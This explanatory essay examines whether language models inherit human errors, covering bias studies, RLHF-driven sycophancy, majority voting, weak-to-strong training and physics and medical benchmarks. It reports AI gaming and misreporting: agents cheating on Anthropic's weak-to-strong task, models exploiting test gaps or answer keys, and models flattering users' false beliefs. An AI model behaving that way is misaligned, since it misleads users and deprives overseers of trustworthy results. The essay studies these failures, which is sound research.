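TruthfulQA tests for false beliefs. Biases in judgement are harder to trace, because a tendency such as anchoring doesn't correspond to any one sentence in the training data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tests whether these biases come from pretraining, from the example answers that developers use in finetuning, or from chance.

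Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models whose training data is public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's set of example answers, Tulu-2, consists of conversations with an assistant, and T5's set, Flan, consists of single requests from more than 1,000 language tasks. They trained each model separately on its own set and on the other model's set, which they call cross-tuning. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which determine chance features of training such as the order of the examples.

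They then measured 32 cognitive biases in each of the resulting 12 models. In the anchoring test, for example, a manager must decide what share of some testing equipment to devote to a new procedure. One version of the question asks only for the share, while the other first asks whether it should be more than 74%. The bias score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means the extra question shifted the answer in the direction typical of people, zero means no shift, and a negative score means a shift the other way.

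Each model had 32 scores, so Itzhak and colleagues could calculate how far apart any two models were. If biases come mainly from pretraining, models that share a pretrained starting point should have similar scores, whichever examples they saw later. If biases come mainly from the later examples, models trained on the same examples should have similar scores instead.

| Models grouped by | Average distance within a group | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
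|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Example answers | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
| Random assignment | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Models with different pretraining were about 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. When models were grouped by example answers instead, the difference was about 4%. Grouping by pretraining also gave a higher silhouette score, which measures how cleanly groups separate, from 0 (no separation) to 1 (a perfect split). But that score was only 0.104, so the groups overlapped a lot.

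Chance also affected the biases. OLMo trained on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status-quo bias (a preference for leaving things as they are) with the three seeds, so the same model and data produced opposite tendencies. Averaging over seeds gave more stable results. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining matters most, with smaller contributions from the examples and from chance, but they do not estimate what percentage of the biases each one explains. They found the same ranking in six versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other groups had trained.

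This is good evidence that pretraining shapes a model's biases, but weaker evidence that the biases come from errors in human text. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training method as well as in training data, and any of these could explain why their biases differ. A better test would be to pretrain the same network on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered but judged too expensive.

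Many of the scores also don't match human biases. People tend to overvalue things they own, but OLMo trained on Tulu-2 averaged −0.55 on this bias, a strong tendency in the opposite direction. Its framing score was 0.52, in the human direction, and many of its other scores were close to zero. A model that had simply copied human biases would have scored positively much more often.

Another difficulty is that the pretrained models showed little bias before the extra training. OLMo's tendency to judge invalid arguments by whether their conclusions are believable rose from 0.00 to 0.53 after its developers trained it on example answers. Itzhak and colleagues assume that pretraining leaves a hidden bias, which later training brings out. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it directly. The models are also small and old by current standards, and the experiment didn't include the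 later stages of training that use human feedback or checkable rewards.

*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2026) followed a newer open model, Olmo-3-7B, through every stage of training, including training with checkable rewards. The researchers gave it 4,442 requests to pick something at random, such as a popular butterfly, and repeated each one 30 times. They also put each request in 30 everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. After training on example answers, the model picked the monarch every time when asked directly and in 93% of the settings. It picked 42 as its random number 73% of the time when asked directly, but in only 13% of the settings.

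Strong preferences that survived this rewording affected 9.8% of requests after pretraining and 12.6% at the end of training. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9% of requests. In this model, the stable preferences came mostly from pretraining, and the later stages added many unstable ones. Part of that increase may be due to the different question format Vo and colleagues had to use for the pretrained model. A model that always picks the monarch butterfly has failed to choose at random, although liking monarchs isn't a false belief.

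### How human feedback adds errors

Some errors hardly appear until after pretraining. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models would abandon correct answers when a question included a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that the answer is C. The pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B switched to the suggested wrong answer in 11 cases, while the version with later training did so in about 5,950. Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B showed the same pattern. Qwen-2.5-7B did not, perhaps because its pretraining data included text from models that had already been through later training.

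Changing an answer to match the user's view is a form of sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as affirming a user's stated or implied belief even when this conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement, and explains how human feedback can increase it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user the other 80%.

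1. Raters compare agreeing answers with correcting ones, and 60% prefer the agreeing answer.
2. To match these choices, the reward model must score agreement about 0.41 higher than correction, because 1/(1 + e^−0.41) is about 0.6.
3. Developers train the language model towards high scores. In the ideal case, this multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to 1, where *r* is the answer's score and β is how hard the developers optimise. The odds of agreement are therefore multiplied by 1.5^β.

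With β = 5, the odds of agreement rise from 1:4 to about 1.9:1, so a slight preference among raters leads the model to agree with the false belief 65% of the time. If only 40% of raters had preferred agreement, the same training would have cut the model's rate of agreement from 20% to about 3%. If the model had never agreed with the false belief before training, the training would have had no such tendency to amplify.

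Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a user's misconception because they share the misconception or because agreement feels more supportive. If they share it, the model picks up a mistake that people make about the subject. If they merely like the supportive tone, the model can end up endorsing claims that the raters would have rejected if asked directly.

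The same process can favour any quality that persuades raters. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites evaluations in which people and reward models sometimes preferred polished, agreeable answers to correct but disagreeable ones. *The Polite Liar* argues that feedback rewards confident presentation over factual grounding. It cites a study in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to physicians' for quality and empathy, though nobody had separately checked the answers' accuracy. Similarly, if raters took longer answers to be more thorough, the reward model would learn to score them higher, and the language model would learn to pad its answers.

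Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several responses made sycophancy more common on these questions and less common on the rest, as their theory predicts.

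### How strongly do raters prefer agreement?

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined human ratings from three public collections, using a language model to grade how far each response agreed with the user. When two responses differed in agreeableness, raters preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in both Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, and about 52% of the time in Community Alignment, which recruited raters in five countries.

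This weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery, especially because they often preferred agreement most strongly when the user was right. But 59% is almost the same as the 60% in the example above, and strong optimisation can turn a preference of that size into a large change in behaviour. The problem is most serious where raters prefer agreement with false claims. For false claims about moral or personal matters, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but in Community Alignment it lost slightly more often than it won. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend a great deal on who does the rating and what the developers ask them to judge.

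People also prefer sycophantic answers in experiments. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 1,604 people read or hold conversations with an AI system about personal conflicts. The system was either sycophantic or willing to disagree. People who got the sycophantic version became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

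Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and chose only posts where the community had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Forum voters can misjudge personal conflicts, but it is hard to believe that they were wrong about half of these cases.

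### How sycophantic are newer models?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, on 3,298 messages. Each message contained a claim that was false, disputed or impossible to verify, and was written to tempt the model into agreeing. A language model judged whether each reply endorsed a claim that it should have challenged. The rate of such endorsements ranged from 0.18% for the least sycophantic model to 47.88% for the most.

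When the researchers put a short profile of the user before the message, the average rate rose by about 7 percentage points. It rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. A profile of someone else had little effect. These figures depend partly on the grader. It matched human judgements on about 92% of test items, but when three grading models judged the same set of responses from the human preference data, the share they flagged ranged from 31% to 42%.

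All 14 models learned from human text, so human text alone cannot explain why one almost never endorses bad claims and another endorses them nearly half the time. Developers' later choices must account for much of the difference.

Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily remove sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 pleasant-sounding values, without mentioning sycophancy. For "social harmony", Claude wrote that the grader should favour answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rewards based on each set of instructions. On average it endorsed bad claims 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite value. The effect was small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to cause it.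 *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a newly trained model can also become more sycophantic depending on which AI model generated its preference data. However, the AI that causes the sycophancy may itself have learned from people.

### Does anything remove the errors?

The third step of the argument holds only if every later influence on the model leaves its human errors in place. These influences include example answers, human feedback, checkable rewards, written-out reasoning and any sources the model can look up. If any one of them corrects an error, the claim is false for that error. Some plausibly do, such as rewards from a proof checker, which gives no credit for a persuasive but invalid proof.

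Later training has reduced some biases and added others. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarises research in which intuitive errors present in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, and other research in which training on example answers introduced biases that the pretrained model lacked. Reward models also start with biases from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models based on Llama favoured words related to agency, while those based on Gemma favoured words related to communion (connection with others). The gap narrowed as the researchers trained the models on more human preference data.

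Some biases are harder to remove than others. When Vo and colleagues trained a model further to make its choices more varied, the share of requests with a wording-dependent preference fell by 10.3 percentage points, but the share with a stable preference fell by only 4.5 points.

The third step is therefore too strong as stated. More plausibly, some human errors survive training, in which case the argument shows only that a model has some human flaws. We have to test the model to learn which flaws it has and how strong they are.

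### The same answer from a different process

A model can also reproduce the range of answers people give without sharing the mental process behind them, so it is unclear whether it has the same flaws. Someone who answers a puzzle about medical testing by saying that a positive test means a 95% chance of illness may have confused two probabilities. A model might give the same answer because "95%" often follows that puzzle in its training text. If so, calling its answer base-rate neglect would misdescribe the cause, even though the output is the same.

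Some biases that look human may not come from people. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace cognitive biases in language models to the models' architecture as well as to training data and human feedback. They and *Bias by Necessity* both point to sequential processing, which can make a model sensitive to the order of information whatever its training text contains. They note that researchers still dispute whether language models reason as people do, but they set that dispute aside and define a reasoning failure by the model's output.

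The cause of an AI system's error doesn't matter to someone deciding whether to act on a particular answer. A patient who is told they have a 95% chance of having a disease, when the true figure is 2%, may agree to needless treatment whether the system confused two probabilities or repeated a familiar string of words.

The process behind a mistake matters more when we want to predict the next one. Someone who ignores base rates will probably do so again with a different illness and different numbers. A model that has only learned a familiar answer might solve the new problem correctly, or it might repeat "95%" where no person would. If we assume it reasons as people do, we may look for its errors in the wrong places.

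## How an AI system can become more accurate than its human teachers

A model that learns from many people can end up with something like their majority opinion, which is often better than the opinion of any one of them. Many human errors are therefore lost while the model is learning from human text. The argument that AI inherits human errors assumes that they survive both this learning and everything that happens to the model afterward.

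### What a majority vote removes

Suppose 11 people independently answer the same yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The majority is right when at least six of them are. The probability that exactly *k* are right is C(11, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of 11. Adding this up for *k* = 6 to 11 gives the majority about a 92% chance of being right. Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 30% to about 8% without making any individual more accurate.

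On a question where most people share a misconception, each person might have only a 30% chance of being right. Swapping 0.7 and 0.3 in the same calculation gives the majority about an 8% chance, much worse than one person's. A bigger group makes both effects stronger. With 101 people, the majority is right more than 99.99% of the time on the first question and less than 0.01% of the time on the second.

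If one question in ten involves a shared misconception, a single person answers 66% of all questions correctly and the majority answers 84% correctly. Misconceptions cause about a fifth of the single person's mistakes but more than half of the majority's.

Developers can take such a vote explicitly by having several people label each picture. A language model's *temperature* setting can have the same effect. At a temperature of 1, the model gives each continuation as often as it predicts that people would. Near 0, it always gives the most probable one. Suppose 40% of chess players would find the best move in some position, while the rest would make a variety of blunders. A model that has learned these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, and every time near 0. But if most players would make the same blunder, the model makes it every time near 0. It would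 likewise always repeat a misconception found in most texts.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can beat every person it learned from. They proved that at a temperature of 1, a perfect imitator can't do better than its best teacher, because its average score is the average of its teachers' scores. At a low temperature it can do better in some cases, such as when it learns from a teacher who usually chooses well but sometimes picks at random.

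An AI system can also become more accurate than its teachers when they specialise in different things. For example, five doctors might each always be right in a different speciality and guess among ten possible diagnoses everywhere else. If cases come equally from all five specialities, each doctor is right 28% of the time. On any given case, the correct diagnosis gets 28% of the answers on average and each of the nine wrong ones gets 8%. A model that learned these proportions and always gave the most common answer would be right every time.

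To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained small networks on text records of games from the chess site Lichess, limiting each network to games by players below a certain rating. The records gave the moves and the result, but not the board or the rules. At a sampling temperature of 0.001, the network trained on players rated up to 1,000 played at about 1,450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1,300 played at about 1,500. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

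Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. For the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably for most of a game and then blunder, and that different players blunder in different ways.

Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation for the failure at 1,500. They measured how varied the players' moves were in common positions and found less variety in the games that included stronger players. They suggest that a 1,000-rated player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random slips, but that the same relationship does not hold between 1,500 and 2,000. If so, the remaining mistakes at 1,500 come from things that few players at that level understand, and a vote among them will not supply the missing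 knowledge. The researchers say their result concerns the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A model trained by a single, much less capable teacher can also surpass that teacher. This matters because people may have to train systems whose work they can't judge well, and human feedback already adds errors when raters prefer a pleasing answer to a true one.

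Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied the problem at OpenAI by letting a small model play the part of the human. They had a model at about the level of GPT-2, from 2019, label examples, and trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, mistakes included. They then compared the result with GPT-4 trained on correct labels. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

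(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student reaches 75%, and correct labels would have taken the student to 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap with ordinary training. It recovered nearly 80% when the training also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers where it disagreed with the teacher. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, ordinary training recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

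The students copied some of their teachers' mistakes. They agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have shared some errors. If a teacher is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, at least 10% of the student's answers must be copied mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes.

A student trained to copy its teacher's labels, mistakes included, can still avoid those mistakes if they are random. Suppose a teacher sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets 20% wrong at random. Nothing in a review shows whether the teacher mislabelled it, so the student's best guess at the teacher's label is always the correct label. If the teacher instead takes all sarcastic reviews at face value, the student can learn to make the same mistake with enough training, because it can recognise sarcasm. *Improving Data and Parameter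 Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) uses the term *pseudo-label correction* for the first effect, where the student avoids the teacher's mistakes. It also describes *coverage expansion*, where the student extends what it learned to cases the teacher's labels did not cover.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a strong model's error is lower than its weak teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. If the teacher's error is 20 on the relevant measure and the disagreement is 6, the student's error is at most 14. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would not improve on it. The paper also finds that the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

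Burns and colleagues also noted that their experiment may be too easy. During pretraining, GPT-4 had little reason to learn the habits of a small, outdated model, but it learned a great deal about how people think. A strong model may therefore copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied the small model's mistakes. This seriously limits what the experiment can show about whether AI systems inherit human errors, because a language model could predict a shared human misconception well.

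In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days improving known methods for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with labels from a Qwen model an eighth of its size, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing findings on a forum. They recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000.

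The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents had not worked on. The second-best method recovered 75% on mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its own production systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

The Claude agents achieved the 97% result partly because they had a reliable test. The student learned from the weak teacher's labels, but the agents received a score for every method they tried, and computing that score required the correct answers. Nobody can search for a good method this way when the correct answers are unknown.

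### Learning from a test

With such a test, a system can outperform both the majority answer of its teachers and the best individual teacher. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly in only 1% of its attempts and gives the same tempting wrong solution in 60%. A majority vote among its attempts would pick the wrong solution. But 500 independent attempts have more than a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of including at least one correct solution, and a program that can recognise correct solutions will find it.

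This search leaves the model unchanged. Reinforcement learning uses the same test to change the model, making the steps in successful attempts more probable. If the model now solves such problems in 20% of its attempts instead of 1%, it will also sometimes solve harder problems that it almost never solved before, and developers can train it on those next. Human examples give this process a starting point without limiting how good the model can become. In 2017, the program AlphaZero learned chess with only the rules and no human games, by playing against itself and learning from who won. It surpassed Stockfish, then a world-champion chess engine.

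This kind of training can remove a misconception that every teacher shares, because the test doesn't depend on what the teachers believe. But it doesn't correct errors that the test doesn't detect.

Training can even create errors if the test is faulty. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts solve a coding task properly and another 4% exploit a gap in the tests. Both kinds pass, so four-fifths of the attempts that training reinforces are cheats. More training will make the model better at cheating, which will raise its recorded pass rate.

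Anthropic's agents gave examples of this during the weak-to-strong project. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. Majority voting is a sensible way to get the answers right, but it defeated the purpose of the exercise. Another agent, which was supposed to train a model to predict whether code was correct, found that it could run the code against some tests and read off the result. The researchers noticed and disqualified both entries.

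Training on automatic tests can teach similar habits to models in general use. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* (2026) reports rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The large gaps between companies suggest that training on tests does not inevitably lead to cheating.

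Using a language model as the test brings back some of the problems of human raters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's impression, but we would expect this behavior from a model trained heavily against such a grader.

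### Proofs that no person had found

The most reliable test of this kind is in mathematics, because a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. But people still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result the first historically significant proof by an AI model and noted that it used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians substantially improved on the result within weeks. Most of what a model reads about a famous conjecture presumably suggests that it is true, so a model that only repeated the prevailing opinion would have been unlikely to look for a counterexample.

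In August, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed further problems that an internal OpenAI model had solved, including one about games played with quantum information that a colleague had worked on as a student (*Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI #189* (2026), OpenAI released solutions on October 6 to 90 of 500 leading open problems in mathematics, using an average of about three hours of computing per question.

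*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) notes that AI agents have also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long asked whether a smooth flow can break down after a finite time. In September, OpenAI released a proof that it can. Agents also proved the "dying percolation conjecture", which concerns random networks, and that proof has a Lean version. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise, so they could hardly have supplied the ideas.

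These proofs show that a model can know things its teachers did not. They are less useful for judging how often models are wrong, because the checker discards failed attempts, and a system may make thousands of them before it finds a proof. To estimate an error rate, we need to count every answer on a fixed set of problems.

### Physics problems with one right answer

Chandra and colleagues assembled such a set for theoretical physics. They asked specialists for research problems whose answers were known to them, unpublished, easy to check and hard to guess. Most of the specialists adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers. One problem, for example, is to redo a calculation about five-dimensional black holes in four dimensions. A solver has to find the original paper, change its equations and solve them numerically, which took one of the paper's authors about a day.

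The 50 problems range from fluid flow to quantum field theory. Chandra and colleagues put specific numbers into each problem so that they could compare final numerical answers instead of relying on a language model to grade them. They ran each of five AI agents on every problem twice, once with web search and once without.

| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
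| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

The best agent cost less than $3 per problem. It solved 49 of 50 problems in a single run, which is compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Either way, progress has been fast. As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues found in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* that the best models left the benchmark's research-level problems mostly unsolved.

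At first GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed several more problems. When Chandra and colleagues went back to the specialists, the specialists' solutions turned out to contain subtle errors. Astra's answers matched the corrected solutions. Training a system only to reproduce specialists' answers would not have favored the correct answers here, but a correct calculation gives the same result whoever does it. The researchers do not describe a similar check on the problems where Astra and the specialist agreed, so a mistake both made could have gone unnoticed.

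Some of the other agents' errors came straight from human-written papers that were correct but covered slightly different problems. Gemini and GLM used the published five-dimensional formulas in the black-hole problem without adapting them. Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting values from a relevant paper even though another problem gave different ones, and it avoided this mistake when it had no web access.

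A grader who checks only the final number can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PHYRD*, graded physics derivations part by part and got less favourable results. The five models they tested completed 49% to 68% of the problems that asked them to derive a published result. Tools helped most of the models with problems about modified theories, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. The two sets of problems differ, so the grading may explain only part of the gap in results.

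### Diagnosing hard cases

Microsoft's system MAI-DxO diagnoses patients by coordinating language models that suggest possible diagnoses, ask questions and choose tests. In 2025, it was tested on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It started with a short description of each case and had to request further information step by step (The Stack, *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, 2025). *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that it reached the correct diagnosis in up to 85% of cases, more than four times the rate of a group of 21 experienced doctors.

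Those doctors had to work without textbooks or colleagues, and the cases were unusually hard. The Stack asked whether the system was good only at "zebras", medical slang for rare diseases. The results can't show whether it was, because all 304 cases came from the journal.

The cases were also simulated, so the system was given the findings it requested and never had to notice anything by looking at a patient. No single doctor knows every speciality, but a model trained on the medical literature has learned from all the specialities, as in the example of the five specialists. We can't tell from the comparison how the system would do against the right specialist for each case, though a hospital may not be able to find that specialist.

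### Judging research proposals

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this with 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. For each proposal, four of them gave a score from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher scored one proposal at least two points above the other, after discussion and with strong confidence.

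A model has to say which proposal a particular researcher preferred. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did so correctly 60% of the time. The other 18 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did no better than a coin toss. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with that researcher's choice 77% of the time.

With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the test can't rank most of the models. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is harder to explain as chance. Baig and colleagues found two faults in the models that contribute to the gap. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals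 from different questions, where this mistake matters less.

The researchers' answers are also weaker evidence of the truth than a corrected physics calculation. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time about proposals written for the same question. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion when the researchers were also strongly confident. In 17% of the disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither people nor models had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals and another 60 to discuss them, an average of ten minutes per proposal.

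### Does checkability explain the difference?

One explanation is that models do well where an automatic test can train and guide them, and badly elsewhere. Several other results from 2026 fit this explanation. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can measure. The best methods reduced them significantly. This was safety research, like the *TASTE* proposals, but the agents could use scores to check whether an idea worked.

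*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) tested agents without such scores, and they did much worse. It gave them the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days to work. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two cases are also too few to give a failure rate.

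*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared over 90,000 research proposals, which six language models wrote from literature available up to 2025, with what people in the same fields published in 2026. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI marked the AI ones down most for their chance of success. AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that they were mostly weak rather than brilliant ideas that people had overlooked. Chandra and colleagues had a similar impression in physics, where agents asked to invent problems seemed to dwell on details that a physicist would find uninteresting, though they stress that they could not measure this.

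But checkability doesn't explain everything. The agents in the two-paper study also broke strict limits on the length of their papers, which a program can easily check. Developers have to actually train a model against a test, not just have one available. They could also measure and penalise a model's sensitivity to the order of two proposals without knowing which proposal is better. And MAI-DxO had no program to check partway through a case whether it was on the right track. It may have done well because medical journals record how thousands of earlier cases turned out, whereas hardly anyone writes up the proposals they decided not to pursue.

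The *TASTE* score also can't show that a model has surpassed its human judges, because a model loses the point when it disagrees with a safety researcher about a proposal. A model with better judgement than the researchers would score less than 100%, and would do worse the more mistakes the researchers shared. By contrast, when GPT-6 Astra disagreed with a physicist, they could recheck the calculation, and sometimes the physicist was wrong. Models with near-chance scores probably don't have better judgement than the researchers, given the other evidence and the models' sensitivity to order.

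A fairer test would have models and researchers predict the results of proposals that someone has since carried out. If the models still did worse, the weakness would be in their judgement of research. If they did better but still disagreed with the researchers on *TASTE*, we would have to question how good the researchers' preferences were.

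## How to tell shared errors from different ones

A language model that gives the same wrong answer as people may have learned the mistake from them. It may also have made it independently, because the problem is hard for anyone with limited time or information. Models may also make other errors that people rarely make.

Models probably learn the myth that people use only 10% of their brains from human writing. If so, a model should repeat the popular version of the myth, and do so most in contexts where writers repeat it. If developers removed the pages containing the myth and trained the model again, it should repeat the myth less often. People and models can also both make mistakes when multiplying two six-digit numbers without writing anything down, because there are many intermediate results to keep track of. We would expect more of these errors with more digits, whatever myths the training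 text contains. Models used to fail at counting the letters in "strawberry", which people find easy, because of how models receive text.

| Explanation | Which items fail | Which wrong answer | After removing human errors from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited from people | Those that people often get wrong in writing or labels | The one people usually give | The error shrinks or disappears |
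| Reached separately | Those that are hard for both, including new ones | Often the same one, if the problem itself suggests it | The error stays |
| Of another kind | Often ones that people find easy | One that few people would give | The error stays, but may change with the model's design |

If people and a model give the same wrong answers to the same items, the model may have inherited the error from human writing or arrived at it separately, and only changing the training data can show which. Failures on different items count against both explanations. An error can also have both causes. People may neglect base rates because the calculation takes effort, and a model that would have struggled with the calculation anyway may also learn the habit from their written mistakes. Removing those mistakes from the training data would then weaken the bias without eliminating it.

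### Error consistency

Two observers who each classify 90 of 100 pictures correctly may get the same ten wrong or a different ten each, so we can't tell from their accuracy alone how many errors they share.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called *error consistency*. They count how often two observers are both right or both wrong, which is the observed agreement. Some agreement would happen by chance. If the observers have accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

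*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two observers are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 5% of items and each is wrong alone on a different 5%, so both are right on the remaining 85%. Their observed agreement is then 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.90, so κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

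| Both wrong | Both right | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1% (independent errors) | 81% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 5% | 85% | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 90% | 1.00 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) explains κ in terms of copying. When two observers are equally accurate, κ is the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other to produce their overlap, if the rest were independent. A κ of 0.44 is the value we would expect if one observer copied 44% of its responses, but the same value can arise without any copying.

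This reading fails when accuracies differ. Suppose a person is right on 75% of items and a model on 95%, and the person gets wrong every item that the model gets wrong. Their errors overlap as much as they can at these accuracies, but κ is only 0.27. If the model were perfect, κ would be zero whatever the person did. A low κ between people and a very accurate system is therefore weak evidence that the system's errors differ from people's. Anyone who relies on a person to check the model also needs to know what share of the model's errors that person would make too, which in this example is all of them.

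Error consistency also takes a lot of data to measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% range for κ was about 0.2 wide even with 400 items. They recommend at least 1,000 items per observer, and a difficulty at which observers get about 75% right and never more than 90%. When they reanalysed earlier results on image recognition, the gap between people and machines held up, but many of the differences between machines did not.

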